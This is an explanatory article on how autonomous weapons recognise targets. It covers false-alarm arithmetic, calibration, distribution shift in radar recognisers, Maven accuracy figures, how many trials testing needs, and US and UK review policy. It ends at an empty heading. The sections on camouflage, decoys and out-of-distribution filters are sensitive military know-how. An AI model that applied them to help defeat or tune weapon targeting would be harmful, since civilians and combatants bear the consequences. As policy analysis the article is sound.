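Suppose a weapon accepts 90% of enemy tanks and 5% of other vehicles as targets, and the search area holds 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them enemy tanks. On average, the weapon would accept 45 of the tanks and 47.5 of the other vehicles. An attack on one of the accepted vehicles would therefore have about a 49% chance (45 out of 92.5) of hitting an enemy tank.

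In general, a randomly chosen object is a target that the weapon accepts with probability p·d, and a non-target that it accepts with probability (1−p)·f. The chance that an accepted object is a real target is therefore

p·d / (p·d + (1−p)·f)

If half the vehicles are tanks, this gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. If one in a hundred is a tank, it gives about 15%. The weapon is the same in all three cases. A munition with one warhead attacks only the first object it accepts, but the chance is the same as long as it meets the vehicles in random order.

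The formula is easier to use with odds. At a base rate of 5%, there is one tank for every 19 other vehicles, so the odds that a vehicle is a tank are 1 to 19. If the weapon accepts the vehicle as a target, those odds are multiplied by d/f, which is 18 here, giving 18 to 19. For 95% of accepted vehicles in the same area to be tanks, the odds would have to be 19 to 1, which requires a d/f of 361. With the detection rate d still at 90%, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall from 5% to 0.25%. Raising d to 100% instead would increase d/f only from 18 to 20, so a crew that worries about hitting the wrong thing should ask about false alarms first.

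Accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all objects that the program classifies correctly, can be higher where a larger share of attacks go wrong. In the example, it is 92.5% where half the vehicles are tanks and 94.75% where one in 20 is, even though half the attacks in the second setting go wrong. A program that never accepted any vehicle as a target would score 95% there.

If the tanks have left before the weapon arrives, p is zero and any attack is a wrong one. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance that the weapon accepts at least one of 20 harmless vehicles is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. (The calculation assumes that errors on different vehicles are unrelated. If all 20 are the same model of lorry, the weapon may well accept every one or none.)

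### Moving the threshold

Engineers can reduce false alarms without improving the recogniser if they raise the minimum score for an attack, but the weapon will then reject more real targets. The table shows this trade-off for a hypothetical recogniser whose scores for targets and non-targets follow two overlapping bell curves. The medium setting gives the 90% and 5% used above.

| Minimum score | Real targets missed | Non-targets accepted | Accepted objects that are targets, at a 5% base rate | The same, at a 50% base rate |
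|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 20% | 21% | 83% |
| Medium | 10% | 5% | 49% | 95% |
| High | 27% | 1% | 79% | 99% |
| Very high | 57% | 0.1% | 96% | over 99% |

When one vehicle in 20 is a tank, going from the medium to the very high setting nearly doubles the chance that an attack is correct, but the weapon then flies past more than half the tanks. When half the vehicles are tanks, the weapon flies past the same share of them, but the chance that an attack is correct rises by only about five percentage points. A setting that suits a road full of refugees therefore removes most of the weapon's value against an armoured column in open country.

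This recogniser can find 98% of targets at one threshold and accept only one non-target in a thousand at another, so a seller could truthfully advertise either figure. A detection rate therefore tells a crew little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. The lowest false-alarm rates are also the hardest to verify, because a tester needs thousands of non-targets to measure a rate of 0.1%.

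### When the scene changes

Both rates hold only for conditions like those in which testers measured them. A distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the ones in which the weapon is used. Sometimes the objects are the same but look different. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives the example of radar pictures taken from a higher angle, which shortens the shadows of familiar vehicles. Heat cameras have a similar problem, because a tank that stands out at noon may be nearly the same temperature as the ground at dusk. In other cases, the weapon encounters a kind of object that was not in its training pictures.

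Some of the best public measurements come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes received along a flight path into a picture of the ground. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey, divides the task into detection, which finds places in a large image that may hold a target, and classification, which identifies what is there. For more than 25 years researchers have compared classifiers on MSTAR, a public set of radar pictures of ten military vehicles, and the best networks now classify about 99% of the pictures correctly. Every picture contains a vehicle, so the 99% figure doesn't help with the formula above, because it doesn't measure how often a network would classify something else, such as a barn, as a target.

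An accuracy figure also doesn't show that the network recognises vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the middle of each radar picture in the MSTAR collection, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the missing vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground in this collection differs between vehicle types in some way that a network can use. Other researchers had warned of this in 2004 and 2005.

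Shaya then used ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of pictures showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. A network trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, was right on 96.8% of further pictures from those scenes but only 22.8% of pictures from factory, urban and woodland scenes. When Shaya showed the network only a square around each vehicle, its accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of its errors.

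That accounts for only 8 of the 74 points lost. The square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's box only 45, so the square still contained a good deal of ground, which may account for some of the remaining loss. The rest has no clear explanation yet. A second network, first trained on about 180,000 radar images, did no better in the new scenes and relied somewhat more on the background.

The viewing angle mattered about as much. Shaya trained networks at some depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down) and tested them at others, keeping the number of training pictures fixed. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89% at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees away and 26% at 45. Results varied widely by angle. Switching between depression angles of 30 and 45 degrees left accuracy above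 70%, but no network scored above 42% at 60 degrees without training there. Adding more training angles didn't help, though it might have with more pictures at each.

These numbers don't convert directly into wrong engagements. Telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling a tank from a bus, and confusing two models of lorry is harmless if neither is on the target list. The study is also one researcher's preprint on public data, and a fielded seeker may have a far better library. Still, it shows that accuracy can fall far below the benchmark score when the scene changes, and that this drop isn't visible in the score itself.

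### The Air Force recogniser of 2021

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a similar drop in accuracy in an experimental target recogniser that the Air Force was testing, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The recogniser performed well on data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When the testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the recogniser was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said.

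He was less worried by the program's low accuracy than by its estimate of that accuracy. He said the program put its success rate at 90%, which made it "confidently wrong", and he blamed the people who had chosen the training data. An operator who saw only the program's scores would have had no warning that anything had changed.

In Simpson's account, the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the drop in accuracy. Shaya's results make it plausible that the angle alone caused much of the drop. The article doesn't give the number of images or specify whether 90% was an average score. Retellings have also made the case sound more like combat than it was. In 2026, Air Force Times described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test with a second sensor.

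Training on more angles and more sensors is the obvious remedy, but Defense One points out that this is harder for the military than for makers of driverless cars, who can photograph pedestrians and streetlights whenever they like. Pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce, and most were taken from whichever viewpoint was useful at the time. Developers therefore generate artificial training pictures, but these may differ from real ones in ways that matter to the program, which would be another distribution shift. Simpson himself didn't think the Air Force should give up on automatic recognition.

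### What a score of 90% is worth

A recogniser's scores are calibrated if answers scored 90% are right 90% of the time. To check this, testers run the recogniser on labelled pictures, sort its answers into groups with similar scores, and compare each group's average score with the share of its answers that were right. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

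Suppose a program gives 1,000 answers, each with a confidence score. For 600 of them the score is about 95%, and 90% are right, a difference of 5 points. For another 300 the score is about 80%, and 70% are right, a difference of 10 points. For the last 100 the score is about 60%, and 60% are right, a difference of 0. Weighting each difference by its share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or 6 points. If every answer in the Air Force test had scored about 90%, the error there would have been 65 points.

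Neural networks tend to give scores that are too high. *A Post-processing Method for Detecting Unknown Intent of Dialogue System* (2020), which is about software that answers users' requests, attributes this to the usual training method, which rewards a network for pushing the scores of all the other classes towards zero, so the winning class ends up close to 1. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw numbers by a constant before converting them into scores. With a constant of 2, raw numbers of 4, 2 and 1 for "tank", "truck" and "background" give "tank" a score of 0.63 instead of 0.84. The order of the classes stays the same, so the program still makes the same mistakes.

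Engineers choose the constant that makes scores match results on a set of labelled pictures. If the weapon then sees targets from a new angle, its accuracy may fall sharply while its scores barely change, so the constant no longer fits. To find a new one, the engineers need labelled pictures from the new conditions, which they did not have.

Calibration can fail even if every tank and truck looks just as it did in the test. Suppose half the objects in the test were tanks, and objects with a score of 95% were tanks 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. Where only one object in 20 is a tank, the odds before scoring are 19 times lower, so an object with the same score has only a 50% chance of being a tank. Software can correct for this if someone enters the new base rate. But a crew that reads "95%" in a manual can't know that the figure came from a test in which half the objects were tanks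 unless the manual states this.

### Objects the program doesn't know

Because the scores for all classes add up to 1, a program trained to recognise only tanks, trucks and background must divide its score among those three when it is shown a combine harvester. Designers can instead let it withhold an answer. In *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*, Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022) gave each class its own minimum score, set so that more of the withheld answers would be wrong than right. Two of the researchers worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory. The minimums are learned from labelled examples, so the method, like temperature scaling, depends on later images resembling those examples.

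A minimum score protects against the harvester only if the harvester scores low. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes that the common use of thresholds for unknown objects assumes such objects will score low, and Shaya's work gives some reason to doubt this. In one experiment, a network learned 40 vehicle types from pictures at 15 degrees, and 30 of those types also from pictures at 60 degrees. Shaya then tested it at 60 degrees on the ten types it had seen only at 15. It named 9% of the pictures correctly and labelled almost nine in ten as one of the other 30 types. When the training set had no pictures at 60 degrees for any type, accuracy was 22%, so adding them for most types had made the network worse at recognizing the rest.

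The system did fairly well on the 30 well-covered types at the new angle, getting 69% right, so a tester who tried only those would have been reassured. Shaya calls the errors "confident" but published no scores for them, so the Air Force case remains the better evidence that scores can stay high when the system is wrong. Shaya also suggests a simple precaution. The viewing angle is usually known, so a system can compare it with the library entries for each candidate and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. A released munition can't consult an analyst, but its designers could make it break off the attack when the gap is large.

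Researchers have also built separate filters for unfamiliar objects. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) describes the usual method, which measures how unusual each input is, rejects those above a cut-off, and classifies the rest in the normal way. Because the filter only accepts or rejects, the class scores of an object that barely passes don't reflect the doubt about whether it belongs to a known class.

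These filters work unevenly. *TriScore* (2026) compares several of them on photographs and handwritten digits. It sets each filter to classify 95% of either the familiar or the unfamiliar images correctly, then counts the errors on the other group. Its own method and its closest rivals had an average error rate of about 50%. Most of the older filters had error rates of around 10% on handwritten digits and above 70% on one set of small photographs. If a weapon's filter were no better than the average, it would either let through many unfamiliar objects or reject many real targets.

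Even a weak filter is worth having. Suppose a filter keeps 95% of the real targets that the weapon in the first example would accept and removes half of its false alarms. The detection rate falls from 90% to 85.5% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2.5%, so at a base rate of 5% the chance that an attack is correct rises from 49% to 64%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because most false alarms come from objects that look like targets. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) proposes a measure of uncertainty for spotting unknown objects and acknowledges that the measure may fail when those objects closely resemble known ones.

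The program could also adjust itself to new conditions as it works. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tested four methods of doing this on artificially degraded photographs. The methods had trouble recognising known classes well while rejecting unknown ones, and they didn't reliably keep unknown objects from influencing their adjustments. A munition that adapted this way over a farming district might adjust itself partly to tractors, and it would no longer be running the program its testers had examined.

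### Camouflage and decoys

Unlike snow, an enemy deliberately changes the scene to make the recogniser fail, and tries new changes when engineers have dealt with the first. In the formula, camouflage lowers the detection rate. Decoys add non-targets of the kind that the weapon is most likely to accept as targets.

Among 100 vehicles, five of them tanks, a weapon with the same detection and false-alarm rates as before would accept 4.5 tanks and 4.75 civilian vehicles on average. If nets and branches halve the detection rate, it accepts only 2.25 tanks but still 4.75 civilian vehicles, so the chance that an attack hits a tank falls from 49% to 32%. As well as saving tanks, camouflage therefore leaves the weapon searching for longer and increases the share of its attacks that fall on civilians.

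If the enemy adds ten dummy tanks to the original area and the weapon accepts 60% of them as targets, the chance of hitting a real tank falls to about 30%. The share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles also falls, from 51% to 31%, because many attacks hit the dummies instead. But harm to civilians may not fall if the dummies stand beside houses, or if the crew sends more munitions to make up for the wasted ones.

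Figures from combat are rare. Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are all camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. He gave no false-alarm rate. The figure is a maker's estimate, but makers seldom have a reason to understate their products' performance. His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator.

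Filters that screen out unfamiliar objects are weakest against decoys, because a good decoy is made to closely resemble something in the library. They may do better against camouflage, but only in the limited sense that the weapon will not attack a netted tank if the filter flags it as unfamiliar, which is the result the enemy wants.

### The Maven figures

Project Maven is a US military programme, begun in 2017, that uses software to find objects in drone and satellite images. It recommends targets to people, who decide what to attack. Several outlets repeat accuracy figures for it that come from a 2024 Bloomberg report.

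Air Force Times repeated the figures in 2026, in the present tense, as Pentagon data. It said Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. An article on the news platform Nordot cited the same report for a narrower claim, that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. If the narrower version is right, 60% is a detection rate for tanks, and someone has since applied it to all objects. Neither version includes a false-alarm rate, so readers can't calculate how many of Maven's suggestions were wrong. Both also omit a figure for human analysts in snow, who presumably did worse than 84%.

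Two older figures for Maven seem to conflict but could both be true. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports an accuracy of about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, says that more than half of the early detections were incorrect. If 5% of the candidates a system examines are real objects, and it detects 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, only 46% of its detections are correct. Neither source gives its counting method, so we can't tell whether this accounts for the difference.

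Later accounts mostly measure speed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) says that performance has "improved dramatically" since an assessment of 2023–24. It supports this with the number of targets struck and the size of the teams involved rather than an accuracy figure. In Defense One (2025), an official says the time between an object's appearance and its detection has fallen by 80%. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image work in 2023, claims "high accuracy" on its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The software has very likely improved since 2024, though these sources don't show by how much, so the 60% figure is best read as a past result.

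Experts disagree about how ready the technology is. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), a report from the American think tank SCSP, argues that the technology for automating image analysis is mature and that military institutions have failed to keep up. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the Department of Defense lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. Both may be right about image analysis, where a program can be useful even if no one can predict its errors, because an analyst sees each suggestion before anyone acts on it. A weapon that selects its own targets requires the predictions that Kuntz says the department lacks the tools to make.

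*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, who helped develop Maven in a series of exercises, noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. They could notice this because they were looking at its results every day. They told the developers, who improved the algorithm's performance across different conditions.

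## How is a weapon tested before it is fielded?

The soldiers who noticed Maven's algorithm getting worse could see its suggestions every day. A crew that releases an autonomous weapon sees far less, so testers must find most of its mistakes before it is fielded, or made available for operations. They usually begin with recorded sensor data and simulation, then fly the seeker over real objects without releasing anything, and finally fire a few live weapons. Each stage is more realistic than the last but also more expensive, so the most realistic tests produce the fewest results. Lawyers and senior officials then use the test results to decide whether the military may have the weapon.

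### From recorded data to live shots

The cheapest test is to run the recogniser on recorded, labelled pictures or radar returns and count its errors. A computer can process 100,000 pictures overnight, so this is also the easiest way to measure a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. The pictures need to show different vehicles, places and days from those in the training set. Otherwise the network may score well for the wrong reason, as Shaya's did when it identified vehicles by the ground around them.

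A recording also shows only the view from the path its aircraft flew, whereas a munition that turns towards an object changes its camera's view. The munition might mistake a barn for a tank from two kilometres away and correct the mistake at 500 metres, but by then it may have flown past the real tank. If the recording aircraft flew straight on, the footage can't show how the munition's flight would have ended.

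In a simulation, what the weapon's sensors see changes as the weapon moves. One method runs the weapon's own software on a computer that supplies artificial sensor readings and calculates how the weapon would fly in response. Another puts the real seeker in front of a projector or radio transmitter, so that its electronics react to an artificial scene. Testers can repeat an engagement thousands of times with different weather, traffic and jamming, and they can put a simulated school bus beside the target without endangering anyone. But the scene contains only the objects that modellers thought to include. For example, a simulation of the Falklands War would have included the converted container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* only if the modellers had known about her.

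In a captive flight, an aircraft carries the seeker over real vehicles or ships while a recorder logs what the weapon would have attacked. The test includes real terrain, haze and often civilian traffic. Because the seeker comes back intact, testers can collect hundreds of encounters with non-targets, which makes captive flights especially useful for measuring false alarms. However, the aircraft usually can't follow the dive to its end, and it may fly higher or slower than the munition would. A difference in height changes the viewing angle, which strongly affected accuracy in Shaya's experiments.

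Only a live shot tests launch, search, target choice and impact together. Each shot uses up a weapon, and safety officers first clear people and ordinary traffic from the range, which removes most of the objects the weapon might wrongly attack. Hitting the only tank on an empty range shows that a munition can detect a tank, but not whether it would have chosen a tractor instead. Testers can park tractors and buses nearby, but they will tend to pick the lookalikes they already know about.

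### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong object in a share r of its engagements. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without an error is (1 − r)ⁿ. A weapon that goes wrong half the time would get through three trials one time in eight, so three clean trials don't rule it out. Testers commonly look for the failure rate that would make a clean run only 5% likely. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

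r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large n it is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials, all without an error | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,197 | 0.25% |

The bound is the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with the results. The real rate may be much lower, since a weapon that never fails would also produce three shots without a failure. Testers need more trials if any of them fail. For example, ruling out failure rates above 5% takes 59 trials if none fails and 93 if one does.

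The last row comes from the earlier example of a search area where one vehicle in 20 is a tank. The weapon needed a false-alarm rate of 0.25% or lower for 95% of the vehicles it accepted to be tanks. To show that the rate is that low, testers would need 1,197 encounters with harmless vehicles without a single false alarm. Live shots can't supply that many encounters, but recordings and captive flights might.

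Those encounters are rarely independent, though. A seeker that rejects a lorry once will probably reject it on the next pass too. Suppose an aircraft carries a seeker past 15 lorries 20 times each, giving 300 results. If they were independent, they would be enough to rule out a false-alarm rate above 1%. Survey statisticians correct for similar results by dividing their number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results per object and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar they are. With m at 20 and ρ at 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so the 300 results are equivalent to about 29 independent ones and can rule out only a rate above about 10%. Adding 15 more lorries would help far more than making 20 more passes over the same ones.

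The bound also applies only to conditions like those of the trials. To rule out failure rates above 5% separately in desert, forest, snow and towns, a team needs 59 trials without a failure in each, or 236 in total. If it runs only the 59 desert trials, the formula still gives a bound of 5%, but a crew in a snowy town can infer almost nothing from it about how often the weapon will fail there.

### What three Tomahawk flights could show

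The US Navy's tests of an upgraded land-attack Tomahawk illustrate the scale of testing before a weapon is fielded. *Tactical Tomahawk Modernization*, by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, reports that sailors from the fleet took part in three live flights, 17 detailed simulated launches and 10 mission-planning events between August 2020 and May 2021. DOT&E judged the testing adequate and the missile operationally effective, but wanted the Navy to correct deficiencies before the upgrade reached the fleet. It put the details in a classified report.

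Even if all three live flights succeeded, they would rule out only failure rates above about 63%. Counting the 17 simulated launches as equal to real ones would lower that limit to 14%. The testers also found four software faults, which the Navy corrected before testing ended. Results from before a correction apply to an earlier version of the software, so the number of relevant trials may be smaller.

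DOT&E had good reasons to accept only three flights. The Tomahawk had already been through nine years of test launches, from 2004 to 2013, and the office mainly needed to know whether the upgrade had made a proven missile worse. A planner also chooses the building that a land-attack Tomahawk hits. None of these tests showed whether the missile could select a target, so the three flights are not a sound precedent for testing a weapon that must select its own.

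The Navy also left a gap in its tests against hackers. It departed from the plan that DOT&E had approved by placing the missile and parts of the planning system "off limits", because it feared that the testers might damage them. The assessment therefore left out some kinds of attacker. This caution is understandable with expensive equipment, but it means that the missile's users know less about the attacks that most worried the Navy.

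DOT&E was much stricter when the Navy wanted the Tomahawk to attack ships. The office had stopped overseeing the missile's tests in 2013 because the results had been consistently good, but it resumed because the mission had changed. In its report for 2016, DOT&E said the Navy planned only a "quick reaction assessment", a limited test that normally supports an initial batch of weapons. But the Navy intended to fit the new seeker to missiles as they came in for routine renewal, possibly as many as 4,000, which DOT&E regarded as effectively full fielding. The Navy also hadn't written formal requirements, so the office used those for LRASM's planned mission and calculated that an adequate test needed 36 flights.

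A year later DOT&E had reduced this to 16 flights, shared between developmental and operational tests, on condition that the Navy built a new simulation. The existing one ran the missile's software against land targets, and DOT&E considered it inadequate for attacks on ships because the surroundings and targets were so different. Land simulations need terrain and buildings, whereas anti-ship ones need moving ships, echoes from waves, decoys and probably merchant traffic. DOT&E also complained that the Navy had no plan to find out what the warhead would do to a ship.

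The public reports don't explain how DOT&E arrived at 36 or 16. According to the table above, 36 flights without a failure would rule out failure rates above 8%, while 16 would rule out only those above 17%. The new simulation had to replace the other 20 flights, which could be reasonable if the Navy could show that the simulation was accurate.

### When to believe a simulation

Engineers check a simulation by using it to predict the result of a live flight and then comparing the prediction with what happened. If they compare only hits and misses, a small number of flights again provides little evidence that the simulation is accurate. A simulation that gets one flight in four wrong would still predict three out of three correctly 42% of the time.

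Engineers can learn much more from a flight if they compare the seeker's readings with the simulation's predictions throughout. The missile may transmit the strength of an echo, or the contrast between a ship and the sea, many times a second. If the simulation closely predicted those readings at 20 kilometres and at five, engineers have good reason to trust it at 10, because known physical laws relate the readings at all three distances. Captive flights provide more such readings for much less money. A few live flights can therefore be enough to check a simulation of a radar seeker that follows stated rules, under the conditions of those flights.

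This reasoning works less well for a neural network. An artificial picture of a tank may look perfect to an engineer but have smoother paint, cleaner edges or more regular grass than a photograph, and the network may respond to any of these differences. Testers can check for this by photographing a real scene, reproducing it in the simulation, and running the recogniser on both versions. If it accepts 90% of the real tanks and 97% of the simulated ones, the simulation overstates how well the weapon recognises tanks. The testers should then correct the simulation or at least treat its results as optimistic. They would also have to repeat the comparison with non-targets, such as hay wagons, because a simulation can be accurate for tanks but not for other objects.

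No simulation can establish how common real targets will be among the objects a weapon encounters in use. If 96% of the attacks in 10,000 simulated searches hit a tank, that figure depends on how many tanks and tractors the modellers put into the scene.

### Ordinary users and lawyers

The people who develop a munition know how it tends to behave. If they have seen it dive at a coach, for example, they would probably never draw a search area across a motorway. Operational testing therefore uses ordinary crews, who set up the weapon from the manual and the training course, under time pressure and preferably against an opposing team that hides its vehicles and puts out decoys. Testers can then see mistakes that arise from the interaction between crew and software. A crew may enter a correct area in the wrong map format, for example, or assume that the weapon will prompt them for confirmation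 when it won't. However, an opposing team from the testers' own country will tend to use decoys that the testers already know.

Lawyers examine whether the military can lawfully use the weapon, and under what restrictions. They consider, for example, whether a crew can direct it at a particular military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians could be excessive. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to review every new weapon this way. The United States never ratified the protocol but carries out such reviews under its own policy. Weapons that need senior approval get a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding.

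A legal review is only as informative as the test results behind it. If lawyers receive a detection rate but no false-alarm rate, they can't judge whether the weapon could tell a military lorry from a farmer's in a village. They can approve the weapon with a restriction, such as use only at sea, but the restriction protects people only if whoever wrote it understood the limits of the tests.

### What the American directive demands

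Directive 3000.09 applies the same testing rules to semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, however the military buys them. The service that owns a weapon must check its hardware and software, test it realistically against opponents who use plausible countermeasures, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Later software changes require further tests, using automated tools and simulation where feasible, to confirm that important safety features still work. The service must also monitor whether changes in the weapon's surroundings require more testing.

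None of these rules sets a numerical standard. The Department of Defense asks for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, but its directive sets neither a minimum number of trials nor a maximum failure rate. The directive does make an under secretary responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so more specific standards may exist elsewhere. A single figure for every weapon would make little sense, because a false alarm over empty ocean does much less harm than one in a town. But without any figure, two programmes can both claim to comply based on very different evidence.

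Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the official responsible for research and engineering at the first and the official responsible for acquisition at the second. Before development, they check that the design keeps engagements within the intended time and area, that its target selection accounts for risks to non-targets, and that a realistic test plan exists. Before fielding, they check the test results, training and monitoring arrangements, and they need proof that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.

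Some weapons must be tested but are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles and drones. If its crew fired it at a particular group of ships, the anti-ship Tomahawk would probably count as semi-autonomous, and the three officials would not review it. DOT&E's objections show that such a weapon can still raise hard questions about target selection.

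A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what officials approved. This rule is hard to apply to neural networks, because engineers have to rerun the tests to know whether retraining has made a substantial difference.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review and its three approvals. The waiver doesn't cover the testing rules or the separate legal review requirement, which are set out in other parts of the directive. Outsiders can't see how strictly officials apply these rules. Just Security interprets the policy as currently authorising no offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report that the military has deployed one, but the department hasn't confirmed this.

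### The British approach

Britain has no close equivalent to the American directive. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which covers military AI in general, from office software to weapons. Project teams must assess ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Each main part of the ministry appoints a senior officer who answers for the responsible use of AI. Lawyers review new weapons separately, as the 1977 protocol requires of Britain.

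JSP 936 is broad enough to cover software that only recommends targets, which the American directive does not cover unless it is part of a weapon system. The American rules are more specific about weapons. For example, they limit each engagement to an intended time and area. British policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

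Neither country's rules set an acceptable rate of wrong engagements. Both sets of rules are departmental policy rather than law, so the minister or secretary in charge can relax them without a legislative vote.

### What changed in Washington

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that much of its work was redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the latest Pentagon budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

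The armed services run most operational tests themselves, so testing will continue with the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) at half its size. But DOT&E approves the test plans of major programmes and can object when a service plans too little testing. In 2016, objecting to the Navy's plan required someone with the time to design a 36-flight alternative. The smaller office will probably examine fewer plans this closely, and it may give little attention to cheap drones, which are the most likely to use machine learning to recognise targets.

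In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force. It treated testing and certification rules as possible barriers to speed and set up a board that can waive requirements unless they come from a statute. Federal law requires operational testing of major weapons programmes before full production, so the board can't waive that. But the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 are policy, and many small drones are too cheap to count as major programmes. The board could therefore, in principle, remove even the tests that the directive's own waiver leaves in place. It's unclear whether the board has done so for any weapon.

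The directive is also due to change. President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations commentary *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue an updated directive and called for annual reviews after that. The update is supposed to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". This could mean stricter tests, looser ones or just clearer definitions.

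The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a new directive, so the 2023 version is presumably still in force. A new one could have been issued without an announcement, since the Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. Commanders may therefore know more than outsiders about which tests the rules require, or they may also be waiting to find out.

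### The Senate's testing rules

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would make the existing review process a legal requirement and add criteria for testing. According to the Arms Control Association, DOT&E would have to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The office would take on these legal duties while losing most of its budget, unless Congress restores the money.

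The draft would also require weapons to record how they selected their targets, and it would create a central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These measures address the loss of evidence that usually occurs when a munition destroys itself. Designers could have the munition transmit its last pictures and scores before impact, but an enemy who jams the radio link would stop those too. Another provision requires people to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. It's hard to see how a munition without a radio link could comply unless the final wording makes exceptions.

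The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it wasn't trying to keep autonomous weapons out of service. Republicans accepted testing rules that came largely from a Democratic bill. The draft was delayed by other disputes. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, 50 to 46 with 60 votes needed, as Democrats objected to military action against Iran and to the bill's cost. The House narrowly passed its own version eight days later.

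The bill had apparently not become law by early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* still describes the final version's contents as uncertain. The bill lapses if the two chambers don't agree on a final version before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA* reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so the testing rules could well return next year.

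The incident-reporting part has a better chance of becoming law than the rest, because the House version also contains a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk. The House programme covers military AI in general and includes security flaws. How much anyone could learn from it about target selection depends on whether units have to report near misses and wrong identifications, or only events that cause damage.

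The Senate draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Hegseth wants a similar command ready by October 2027, and his staff plan to use existing powers if Congress doesn't act, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

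Such a command could make tests more realistic by running them with the crews who will use the weapons. But the people responsible for getting drones into service quickly would also decide whether the drones had passed. The armed services already have a milder form of this conflict of interest, since each tests its own weapons, and DOT&E exists largely to correct for it.

### The case for fielding sooner

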